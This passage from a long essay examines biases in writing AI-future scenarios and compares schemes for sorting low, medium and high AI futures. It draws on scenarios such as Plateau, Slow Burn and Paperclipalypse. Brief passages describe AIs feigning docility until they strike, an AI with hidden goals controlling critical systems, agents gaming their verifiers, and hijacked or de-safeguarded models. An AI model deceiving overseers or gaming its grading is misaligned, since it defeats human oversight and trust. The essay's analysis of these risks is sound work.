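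Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use similar reasoning to defend their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would kill humanity and includes one story of how it might. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they accept that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. They argue that the ending is still predictable if almost all paths lead to it, and that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing than the one they had room for. But a hundred stories by people who expect ruin would mostly show what those people expect. To show that ruin is likely, the stories would have to cover a large share of the total probability. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the book's general arguments have to support its conclusion.

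Adding up the probabilities of stories also gives too high a total if the stories overlap. Insurers and banks could both dismiss their staff, for example, so adding the probabilities of those two stories counts some futures twice. If twenty stories with a probability of 2 per cent each can overlap, the probability of the threat could be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent (33 per cent if the stories are independent). A writer can avoid overlap by sorting the stories by a question with only one answer, such as which industry dismisses people first. The total can also be wrong because people estimate small probabilities badly. If each story's true probability is 0.2 per cent rather than 2 per cent, the twenty add up to 4 per cent rather than 40.

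### Which details the threat depends on

A detail of a scenario is essential if the threat would not arise without it, and incidental if it can be wrong without affecting the threat. A reader can tell which it is by changing the detail and checking whether the threat would still arise. In the layoffs story, the threat was a wave of job losses too sudden for unemployment insurance to handle, followed by mortgage defaults.

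| Detail | Change | Effect on the threat |
|---|---|---|
| The recession begins in March 2028. | It begins in 2030. | It survives, unless states have enlarged their insurance funds by then. |
| Insurers dismiss their staff. | Banks do. | It survives. |
| Two million people lose their jobs within a year. | The same number lose them over ten years. | It disappears, because the funds can pay and many people find other work in time. |
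| A recession gives companies an occasion to dismiss people. | There is no recession, and companies shrink by not replacing people who leave. | It probably disappears. |

The recession matters to the threat because it makes the dismissals happen all at once. An economist who argues that companies would shrink slowly is therefore raising a serious objection to the threat, while one who argues that banks would act before insurers is only correcting a detail of the story.

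Changing each detail once is not always enough to show what the threat depends on. If a stock market crash replaces the recession, employers may still dismiss people all at once, and the threat remains. The recession is then incidental, and the essential detail is a shock that hits many employers together. Someone who tries only the stock market crash might wrongly conclude that no shock is needed. A writer should describe each essential detail as broadly as the threat allows, partly because the broader description is more probable.

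It is also unclear how much else in the story should change with the detail. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981) give the example of a civil war in Saudi Arabia. Someone imagining its consequences can add the war to the present world and change as little else as possible, or first imagine a world in which such a war would be unsurprising. Similarly, if the layoffs move to 2040, a writer can change only the year, or allow for twelve more years of elections, retraining and new insurance laws. The fuller change is more realistic but requires more guesses.

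Kahneman and Tversky also found that people who imagine how an event could have gone differently overlook some of the possible changes. They told students a story in which a drugged teenager drove a truck into Mr Jones's car at a junction and killed him, then asked how his family would finish the sentence "If only...". In one version, Jones had taken an unusual route home, and 33 students changed the route while two changed the time he left work. In the other, he had taken his usual route but left early, and eight changed the route while 16 changed the time. No one in either group mentioned that he would have lived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. People tended to replace something unusual with something normal, and seldom replaced one ordinary number, such as an arrival time, with another.

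The students also focused on the person whose relatives they were answering for. In another version, they learned more about the teenager, Tom. Of those who answered for Tom's relatives, 68 per cent removed him from the scene, for instance by keeping the truck keys away from him. Only 28 per cent of those who answered for Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

This was a preliminary study of a road accident, but it gives scenario writers a reason not to rely on intuition when they test details. A writer who finds the recession surprising will probably try the story without it, but may never ask what happens if unemployment benefit lasts 40 weeks instead of 26, or if mortgage lenders, who hardly appear in the story, agree to wait for their money. Checking the draft line by line, including the numbers and the minor characters, takes longer but is more likely to catch such details.

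### Why a detailed story seems likely

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations in the same year. By the conjunction rule, the second probability cannot be higher. But the average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

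The results, which they published in 1983, showed the same pattern for other events. The forecasters assigned a probability of 0.22 per cent to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. In a separate study, students in Canada assigned a probability of 2.2 per cent to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 per cent to such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

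Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read about Poland may also have thought of a path to the break that the others had missed. In that case the 0.14 per cent estimate was the mistake, and the detail about Poland drew attention to a danger, as a scenario is supposed to. The averages cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which is wrong.

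This defence does not apply to another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students could bet on one of several sequences of colours and would win 25 dollars if theirs came up. One choice was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never come up without the shorter one coming up too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence. The extra green made the sequence look more typical of a mostly green die, although the students learned nothing new from it.

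Adding a motive to a story can have a similar effect. Another group of students ranked four possible findings of a police investigation into a businessman. They ranked "he killed an employee to stop him talking to the police" as more likely than other students ranked "he killed an employee". A large part of the case for writing scenario timelines is that the writer has to explain why each actor does what the plot requires. These explanations help a reader check the story, but they also make it seem more likely than it is.

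Kahneman and Tversky call the mental habit behind such judgements the simulation heuristic. People run a model of the situation in their heads, and the more easily it produces an event, the more likely they judge that event to be. The method often works, since likely events tend to be easy to imagine. But a published scenario describes one course of events for its readers, which makes that course unusually easy to imagine.

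From informal observation, Kahneman and Tversky thought that the plausibility of a story depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. A reader who judges that way will find the ten-step story about 80 per cent likely, when the correct figure is 11 per cent. They also hypothesised, while noting a lack of research, that people underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. None of the twenty stories seems likely, so a reader may dismiss the threat they describe, which has a 40 per cent chance. People who judge this way would therefore overrate a well-told story and underrate the threat it describes. Kahneman and Tversky also hypothesised that readers favour stories with dramatic turning points and underrate slow changes. If so, an AI that breaks out of a data centre will get more attention than a gradual loss of office jobs.

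### When experts imagine more futures

If one vivid story misleads people, imagining several might seem to help, and scenario consultants sell businesses exercises of this kind as a way to reduce overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea on professional observers of politics and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had the experts imagine many ways Canada might break up or stay together, and different futures for the Japanese economy.

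According to Econlib (2006), the probabilities that experts gave to all the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158 per cent. Each story made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts did not lower the probabilities of the other outcomes to compensate. They also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen.

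The effect depended on how the experts thought. Tetlock called those who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily "foxes", and those who apply one big theory to everything "hedgehogs". Foxes usually made better forecasts, but in the scenario exercises they took the stories seriously and their scores got worse. Hedgehogs scoffed at stories that did not fit their theory, and their scores stayed the same, as Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* recounts. Econlib adds that foxes who specialised in the subject did worst of all.

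Hedgehogs, meaning experts with strong theories and a liking for settled explanations, are not the best people to ask about threats. Tetlock and Lebow (2017) found in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* that such experts were more likely to deny that history had nearly gone another way. Someone who is sure that past crises could only have ended as they did will probably learn little from a near miss.

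The exercises covered only two subjects, and Canada did not break up. If it had, the experts who raised their estimates of a break-up might have looked wise, but a total of 158 per cent is wrong whatever happens. This weakens the case for adding up the twenty stories, since each 2 per cent may be too high simply because somebody wrote the story. Dividing each estimate by 1.58 would bring the Canadian total back to 100 per cent, but we still wouldn't know which stories the experts had overrated most.

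Tetlock measured how accurate the experts' probabilities were, so his results are weaker evidence about whether scenarios find threats. A scenario exercise can make those probabilities less accurate and still bring up a danger that nobody had considered. Planners avoid much of the problem if they use stories to list threats and another method to judge how likely they are.

### Remedies and their limits

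People who write scenarios know most of these dangers. The AI Futures Project warns of illusory confidence and anchoring on one path. It also warns that readers get stuck on specifics, because a story does not show which details its conclusion depends on or which ones the writer is sure of. A narrator can hardly write that the United States nationalises AGI "with 38% probability", since the story has to either include the event or leave it out. The project links anchoring to the simulation heuristic, because a writer who has worked out one future in detail can imagine it more easily than futures nobody has written.

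The project's main answer to anchoring is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branching points. This helps a writer who has considered only one path, but it resembles the exercise that raised the Canadian total to 158 per cent, so the scenarios' probabilities should be added up as a check. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, called a total above 100 per cent a warning sign of incoherent judgement. The check works only if no two scenarios can both happen, and it works best if the list includes "none of these". Several stories by one team can also share a mistake. If all of them assume that AI agents can do routine office work reliably, their agreement about layoffs is not evidence for that assumption.

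Writers can also put probabilities in a separate document from the story. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, propose combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Many scenario planners would resist this because they think there are too many possible futures to judge by anything except plausibility. The objection is strong for a whole ten-step story, but weaker for a narrower question such as whether a state's insurance fund will run out before 2032. People can later score forecasts on narrow questions, though for rare events they need many forecasts before the scores mean much. It also seems wise to estimate the threat's probability before writing the story and again afterwards. If the estimate has risen, the writer can ask whether the story gave a new reason to expect the threat or only made it easier to imagine.

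The wording of the question matters too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins examines this claim at length in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support Gigerenzer. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In one group, 65 per cent gave a higher figure for the second description, though it is narrower. When students were asked instead how many of 100 men fit each description, 25 per cent made the mistake. The share fell to 11 per cent among students who also first estimated how many of the men were over 55.

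A scenario writer could similarly imagine 1,000 futures that start from today and estimate in how many the insurance funds run out, and in how many of those the insurers dismissed people first. This should at least keep the writer from judging the story more likely than the threat. Both numbers could still be wrong, because the writer can't count futures the way a survey counts real men.

Writers can also mark how confident they are in each detail. *AI 2027* came with supplementary material, expandable boxes and many footnotes, which the AI Futures Project recommends for this purpose. Readers may skip the notes, though, and even honest labels can mislead those who read them. If all ten steps are labelled "likely", a reader may well conclude that the whole story is likely. It would help to mark the essential details as well and to give one probability for the threat itself, so that readers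 who disagree know which part to dispute. For the layoffs, a note could explain that the month and the industry are guesses, that the threat depends on a sudden shock and underfunded state insurance, and that the writer gives the threat a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2032.

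## How low, medium and high futures are defined and told apart

The layoffs in the invented timeline require AI agents that can do routine office work reliably. If AI stalls before that point, insurers have no reason to dismiss anyone. If superintelligence arrives first, a governor may have more serious problems than the unemployment fund. A planner therefore has to know what sort of future a threat belongs to. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues offer three labels for these futures in a note on the title of *A Medium Scenario*.

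The note defines low scenarios as "futures where novel AI has little effect", medium scenarios as "ones with large effects of AI short of ASI", and high scenarios as "ones where superintelligence creates dystopia, utopia, extinction, etc." It describes these terms as non-standard. The note is only a few lines long and can't be expected to settle every case. But two people would sort some futures differently, and the labels don't help a planner with those futures.

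### Two tests on one scale

Low, medium and high AI futures are defined by both how large AI's effect is and whether superintelligence exists.

| | AI has little effect | AI has large effects |
|---|---|---|
| **No superintelligence** | Low | Medium |
| **Superintelligence exists** | Low, if one reads the definition literally | High, if superintelligence causes effects on the scale of utopia or extinction |

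The bottom row is the hardest to classify. Suppose a superintelligence cures most cancers, but governments otherwise restrict it tightly. The effect is large, but the AI is not "short of ASI", so the future is not medium. It is hardly a utopia either, so it counts as high only if the "etc." in the definition covers such cases.

The top row is also unclear, because the note does not define the boundary between "little" and "large". The word "novel" is ambiguous too. If developers stopped building new models tomorrow and companies spent ten years putting today's models to use, many jobs might change. That future is low if "novel AI" means AI that does not exist yet, and medium if it means AI as a new technology. The broader second meaning is better suited to finding threats, because a clerk who loses her job to AI needs the same insurance whether the model is old or new.

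Earlier writers usually applied only one of the two tests. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collects earlier definitions of "transformative AI". Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, tests only the effect of AI, requiring a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Michael Horowitz's, from 2018, considers only what the AI can do, and covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence".

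Experts also give very different dates for the two. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work, was 2116. This 69-year gap is much larger than the ten to 15 years by which changing a question's framing can shift such answers.

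### Cases that strain the labels

If terrorists used an AI well short of superintelligence to engineer a virus, and the pandemic killed a billion people, that would be a medium future. It would still be medium if the virus killed everybody, because extinction counts as high only when superintelligence causes it. Medium futures therefore have no upper limit on harm. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for British policymakers, warns that AI could do significant harm even without dramatic gains in capability, and includes AI's dual-use scientific abilities among the risks. The label still helps planners somewhat, because without a superintelligence the attackers are people, so Barak's advice to screen orders for synthetic DNA still applies.

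A future with a superintelligence that hardly anyone uses is harder to classify. Suppose a company builds one, and the government locks it in a guarded building where a few officials consult it once a month. If little changes outside, the future is literally low, but connecting the machine to the internet could change that within days. The Government Office for Science accepts that high capability can coexist with low adoption, for instance where access is tightly restricted or laws and habits limit use. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will have more users.

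Sarma and colleagues describe this situation better than the three labels do, because they separate three stages. First a capability exists, probably only inside the company that developed it. Then companies build it into widely used products. Finally it begins to have measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security. The locked-up superintelligence has reached only the first stage. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it, but software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), and a sufficiently capable AI might help to spread itself. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to base security measures on what AI can do and labour policy on what it has started to change. An interior ministry should therefore treat the locked-up superintelligence as a possible high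 future as soon as it exists, while an employment ministry can wait until it starts to affect jobs.

An AI that surpassed every expert in mathematics but was mediocre at everything else would be too narrow to be a superintelligence, so the future would not be high. It would be low if the AI's proofs interested only mathematicians, and medium if one of them led to a quick way of breaking the encryption that banks rely on, even though the AI's abilities would be the same in both cases. Experts do expect AI to advance faster in mathematics than in general ability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous Millennium Prize problems by 2040. Yet the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of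 AI companies were saying about imminent superintelligence. The future would be harder to classify if an AI moved far ahead in mathematics, biology and programming, then in persuasion, then in law. At some point it would qualify as superintelligent, but people would disagree about when.

The labels rank the size of AI's effect, not how good it is, so utopia and extinction are both high. A low future could be a relief to a translator and a disappointment to a patient waiting for a cure. If AI takes a third of all jobs and the people who held them live comfortably on a public income, the future is medium, because AI has still transformed working life. If states enlarge their insurance funds before the layoffs of 2028, the threat disappears but the future remains medium. Anyone classifying a future also has to decide what to measure. Someone who looked only at household incomes might see little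 change despite mass unemployment, and call the future low.

A label of low, medium or high needs a date, because the world could be medium in 2030 and high in 2035. In June 2025, Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues considered "at least a medium future" nearly certain within five to ten years, a wording that allows for a medium future that later becomes a high one. The Government Office for Science likewise expects that the real future could move from one of its scenarios to another, and it adds that a slowdown could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later. A planner who treats a medium future as permanent might prepare for the layoffs it brings but not for a high future that follows.

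A commenter on *A Medium Scenario* described a future in which superintelligence turns out either misaligned and ready to take over the world, or aligned but usable only to help its users get the most out of their own brains. He asked whether the aligned version would count as medium. By the definitions it does not, because superintelligence exists, and it counts as high only if the people it helps go on to build a utopia or something equally drastic. "Medium" is still the most useful label for it. An insurance clerk with such a machine would work as well as she possibly could, but no better. A country full of such clerks would change a great deal, but only within the limits of human ability, and its dangers would come from unusually capable people. The test should therefore be what people can get an AI to do, not what it could do in principle. The definitions need no such adjustment for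 the misaligned version, because it acts for itself.

### Other ways to sort AI futures

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wanted a scale that did not depend on human-level AI at all. They sort AI by the change it could bring about, and count only change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. Nobody could remove electricity from a modern country, for example, without a catastrophic loss of life. They distinguish three levels:

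- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life and society, as electricity did.
- Radically transformative AI could also change measures of human progress and well-being as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

The levels differ in how broad and how extreme a change is, and the change must also be irreversible. If two million office workers lose their jobs in 2028 and nearly all have found new ones by 2032, the layoffs fall below even the lowest level because they were reversed. Yet the workers' mortgage defaults would have been just as painful as if the job losses had been permanent. Requiring a change to be "large" rather than irreversible is therefore a better test for finding threats, though it is harder to apply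 consistently.

The top level does not correspond to high futures either. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think AI could be radically transformative without fully human-level intelligence, for instance if many separate services together performed most economically relevant tasks. That would be an industrial revolution in a medium future. They also concede that their boundaries are debatable, because surveillance, which they treat as a narrow case, might entrench authoritarian governments and so change far more than policing.

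*Five Worlds of AI* (2023), by Barak and another computer scientist, Scott Aaronson, most clearly separates how much AI changes the world from whether the change is good. It describes one world in which AI disappoints and two pairs of worlds in which it does not. In AI-Fizzle, AI resembles nuclear power, which has mattered but never fulfilled its early promise. Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions, and in both AI causes a revolution about as large as the industrial one. In Futurama it reduces poverty, while in AI-Dystopia it spreads surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. Superintelligent AI looks after humanity in Singularia and wipes it out in Paperclipalypse.

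Aaronson and Barak point out that people living in the same future might disagree about whether to call it Futurama or AI-Dystopia. People are more likely to agree on how large AI's effects are, which is a practical reason to use labels that don't depend on whether a future is good. One reader of their post suggested that people who worry about AI agree on nothing because some are debating Futurama against Dystopia while others are debating Singularia against Paperclipalypse. In the terms of *A Medium Scenario*, the first group assumes a medium future and the second a high one.

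People living in one of these worlds can find it hard to tell which one they are in. In Paperclipalypse, AIs that are not yet ready to act pretend to be docile tools, so the world looks like Futurama until they strike. Before then, people would have every reason to believe, wrongly, that their future was medium.

Governments and think tanks tend to start from what AI can do. The Government Office for Science sets out three trajectories for 2030. In the slowest, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the middle one, it matches most humans at most of them, and in the fastest, it outperforms experts at virtually all. The office divides these into five scenarios using five further uncertainties, such as security and adoption. Two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 out of 5 for capability, but Slow Burn is a low future and Open Frontier a medium one.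 Slow Burn also scores 1 for adoption, while Open Frontier scores about 3, with cheap and freely available models spreading widely, considerable job losses and widespread malicious use. After comments from reviewers, the office separated job losses from adoption to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how it affects their work.

The AI in Take-Off, the office's only scenario on the fastest trajectory, falls just short of the definition of superintelligence. It beats experts at virtually everything, but has a significant advantage only in certain domains. By 2030 it has hidden goals, controls critical systems and could cause severe harm, but the outcome is still undecided. Take-Off is best read as the start of a high future.

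*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) places the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios on a chart by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and notes that the positions are approximate. Neither axis measures AI's effect, so a single point can cover both a low and a medium future. The slowest scenario, Plateau, has one ending in which AI becomes an ordinary tool and another in which hackers use open models for a wave of attacks. However, the low, medium and high labels leave out concentration, which matters because medium AI controlled by three companies creates different threats from medium AI on every laptop.

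*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, sorts futures by capability alone. In its four scenarios, progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated. The paper describes each scenario by scoring AI on nine sets of abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. It also includes variants with uneven scores, such as an AI that is highly capable but forgetful. Separate scores describe an AI that excels only at mathematics better than any single threshold does. Superintelligence appears only as a variant of the scenario in which progress accelerates.

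The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, uses three scenarios for 2030, summarised in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that would take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents were told that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. An ability counted only if AI could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

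These schemes match the three labels only roughly:

| Classification | Sorts by | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Breadth and extremity of irreversible change | Below all three levels | All three levels, if the AI is short of superintelligence | Radically transformative, if superintelligence is the cause |
| Aaronson and Barak | Size of the change, then good or bad | AI-Fizzle, roughly | Futurama, AI-Dystopia | Singularia, Paperclipalypse |
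| Government Office for Science | Capability, then five other uncertainties | Slow Burn | Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Take-Off, nearly |
| Özcan and colleagues | Speed and concentration | Plateau with its good ending | Plateau with its bad ending, Big AI | Rapid take-off through self-improving AI |
| Sarma and colleagues | Stage reached | No transformation yet | Transformation by AI short of superintelligence | Transformation by superintelligence |
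| Hobbs and colleagues | Capability | Stalled or slowed progress, if effects stay small | Any of the four, if effects are large and there is no superintelligence | The superintelligence variant, if its effects are vast |
| Karger and colleagues | Capability | Mostly slow, if effects stay small | Any of the three, if effects are large and there is no superintelligence | Part of rapid |

The "low" column contains hardly any futures in which AI has little effect. In AI-Fizzle, AI still has a significant impact. The Government Office for Science's lowest capability score still means AI substantially better than that of 2026, and its lowest adoption score still means widespread use. In the OECD paper, companies keep finding new uses for existing AI even when progress stalls. Planners have little use for scenarios in which AI changes little, so their scarcity is poor evidence that such a future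 is unlikely.

### Published probabilities

Most of these schemes omit probabilities by design. The Government Office for Science treated likelihoods as outside the scope of its work, and Aaronson and Barak did not try to assign them. Hobbs and colleagues assigned none because they thought the future of AI was too uncertain, and they found the evidence too weak to discount any of their four classes.

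Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for probabilities from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public. The averages below come from the institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, except those for the slow scenario, which come from Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

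| Group | Slow progress by 2030 | Moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 61% (47% moderate, 14% rapid) |
| AI experts | 38% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 55% |
| General public | 41% | 59% |

The slow column gives the probability that AI progresses slowly, which is different from the probability of a low future. Open Frontier shows how AI can progress slowly and still have large effects, or progress quickly and have small ones if few people adopt it. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI but forecast American economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came more from different views about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve.

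Economists were especially unsure about the rapid scenario. Their 80 per cent interval for annual growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent. At the bottom of that range, AI surpasses humans at most tasks, yet the economy grows more slowly than the 1.7 per cent that official and private forecasters typically assume for the long run. Slow growth can hide upheaval, so even that future might not count as low. But a forecast of AI capability still leaves much of the choice between low and medium open.

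If superintelligence were at work in 2030, "rapid" would presumably be the closest of the three descriptions. So if the economists answered consistently, their average probability for a high future by 2030 is at most about 14 per cent, and probably lower, since the rapid scenario also covers AI that is short of superintelligence. This limit does not apply to later years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) reports a survey that asked when a rapid scenario would arrive, which is a better question because the world may be medium in 2030 and high in 2035.

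Earlier figures from the institute's expert panel in 2025 need more caution. The published summary said that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 per cent chance of slow progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) that the question had instead asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who is certain how AI will develop, but expects 60 per cent of colleagues to call the result moderate and 40 per cent to call it slow, would still answer 60 and 40. The economists' study avoids this problem because it asked for the respondents' own probabilities.

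The critic's other complaint, that even the slow scenario is very demanding, applies to both surveys. Respondents had to choose the closest match, so anyone who expected AI to stop improving also had to choose "slow". The average economist must therefore put the chance of a complete standstill below 39 per cent, but the survey cannot show how far below. In programming, at least, the slow scenario no longer looks remote. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that by February 2026 the best models could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours. That benchmark result is still some way from doing half of all day-long freelance jobs as reliably as a person.

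No comparable figures exist for the three labels. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues called at least a medium future "nearly certain" without giving a number or saying how large AI's effect has to be to count as medium. An economist who expects growth of 2.5 per cent might accept most of the events in their story and still consider AI's effect small. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues would have to choose a measure and a threshold before anyone could score the claim, for example that AI puts at least 5 per cent of American workers out of a job by June 2035.

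## Low futures, in which AI changes little

Suppose the invented timeline goes wrong at its first entry. In spring 2027 a developer does start selling an agent that handles insurance claims, but in 2035 insurers employ about as many people as they do now. The agent might never become good enough, it might cost too much, insurers might take decades to reorganise around it, or politicians might stop them from using it.

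### Four ways for AI to change little

If capability stalls, the agent handles ordinary claims but gets unusual ones wrong, and later versions are hardly better. In Plateau, the slowest of its five scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations gives a technical reason for such a stall. Developers have used up the good text on the internet, and artificial substitutes are costly and work badly. They turn to training agents by trial and error, with a second program, called a verifier, grading each attempt. This works well for coding and mathematics, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. But every field needs its own verifier, and the agents often learn to get good grades from it without learning the task.

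High costs could have the same effect even if the agent worked. AI companies' customers may now be paying less than the full cost of what they use. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. If investors stopped covering such losses, prices could rise. So far, however, prices have been falling. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that American customers of the payments company Ramp paid on average 21 per cent less per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in October than in September. If a developer went bankrupt, its open models would also remain available. High costs therefore seem more likely to keep businesses from getting far more powerful AI than to make them give up what AI already does for them.

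Slow adoption has the best historical support. Electricity took decades to raise productivity in American factories because owners gained little from just replacing steam power with electric power. The large gains came after they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. An insurer that adopts an AI agent would similarly have to decide who checks the agent's decisions and who pays for its mistakes.

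Political limits on AI produce a low future only if they stop people from using AI, not just from developing more powerful kinds. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario by the *AI 2027* team, the United States and China agree to a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, economic growth would still roughly double every year. A law that required a person to decide every insurance claim would protect insurance clerks much better than this deal, but it would not protect clerks in other countries or trades.

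### "Plateau" and its two endings

Plateau assumes that AI capability reaches a ceiling, agents fail at long tasks, adoption is slow and investment falls short. By mid-2026 in the scenario, developers have trained models with more than 100 times the computing power used for GPT-4, yet these models still get simple physics wrong. Specialised agents do better, and accountants use them daily. Investors lose patience, and developers turn to smaller models that run on phones and laptops. In early 2027 the leading company, FrontierAI, makes a last attempt with five times more computing power than any public model has used.

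In the good ending, "A bright winter", the new agent is only slightly better. FrontierAI's chief executive mentions a possible "AI winter", AI shares plunge, and many start-ups close or become consultancies. Everyone else has time to adjust. Doctors learn to check what AI recommends, large companies strengthen their defences against a rise in cybercrime, and by 2029 people regard AI as one more tool.

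In the bad ending, "Decentralised mayhem", FrontierAI's attempt succeeds. Four months later a rival publishes a comparable model that anyone can download, with protections against retraining it for harmful purposes. In December 2027 researchers break those protections without making the model less capable, and uncensored copies spread. Hackers then attack so many targets at once that shops, logistics networks and town governments cannot cope. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already online. Small businesses end up paying AI companies to protect them from a danger the industry created.

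Only the good ending is a low future. In the bad ending, AI capability begins improving again just before the trouble starts, so the two endings can't show that a stall by itself leads to mass hacking. They do show how a planner who expected the stall to last would be unprepared. Less than a year before the attacks, policymakers in the story dismiss FrontierAI's success as an isolated case. The Centre for Future Generations itself considers futures without disruption unlikely, because even wide use of existing AI could change the nature of work.

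### "Slow Burn"

In Slow Burn, a scenario from the British Government Office for Science, the slowdown comes later, after 2028, and AI becomes much better before then. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and can match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks. It still needs occasional help, and skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. Companies use AI widely but give it little freedom, because they worry about reliability and about who is liable when it fails. Populist parties campaign against AI, which discourages its use in hospitals, schools and courts.

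This scenario combines at least three of the four reasons for a low future, and none of them has to be very strong. An agent that needs occasional supervision might be worth having if the law were clear about who is to blame for its mistakes, or if voters did not mind. Competition keeps AI affordable, so cost is not an obstacle.

In a low future, the economy hardly grows any faster. Most people keep their jobs, though junior staff in software, customer service and accountancy find fewer openings. People who lose their jobs often accept much lower pay elsewhere. The label "low" describes the whole economy, so AI can still transform a single occupation, such as programming, in a low future.

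### Dangers that need no further breakthrough

Both scenarios contain ways for serious harm to come about:

| Threat | Plateau | Slow Burn |
|---|---|---|
| Investment collapse | AI shares plunge after a disappointing training run. | A market correction in 2028 reduces credit and British business investment. |
| Reliance on unreliable systems | Agents lose track of long tasks and state errors with confidence. | Agents delete documents, and attackers can hijack them. |
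| Misuse of widely available models | Hackers use an open model without its safeguards (bad ending). | Hostile states send agents to win over voters in online conversations. |
| Dependence on AI companions | Companions become more addictive. | Many young people rely on them for friendship, therapy and romance. |
| Surprise | Policymakers overlook a breakthrough (bad ending). | A new kind of AI ends the slowdown before institutions are ready. |

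An investment collapse is the threat most closely tied to a low future, because it happens when AI earns less than investors expected. Anthropic alone already has infrastructure commitments of $518 billion or more and a 2028 revenue target of $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026). In Slow Burn, the big technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession, but that mild outcome depends heavily on who lent the money. If banks and pension funds had financed the data centres, people who had never used AI could lose savings or jobs in the collapse.

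The software company Epic sold hospitals an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the signs it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection. Better AI might have avoided this mistake, so the threat from relying on AI that does not work could be worse in a low future than in one where the technology keeps improving.

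### "AI as Normal Technology"

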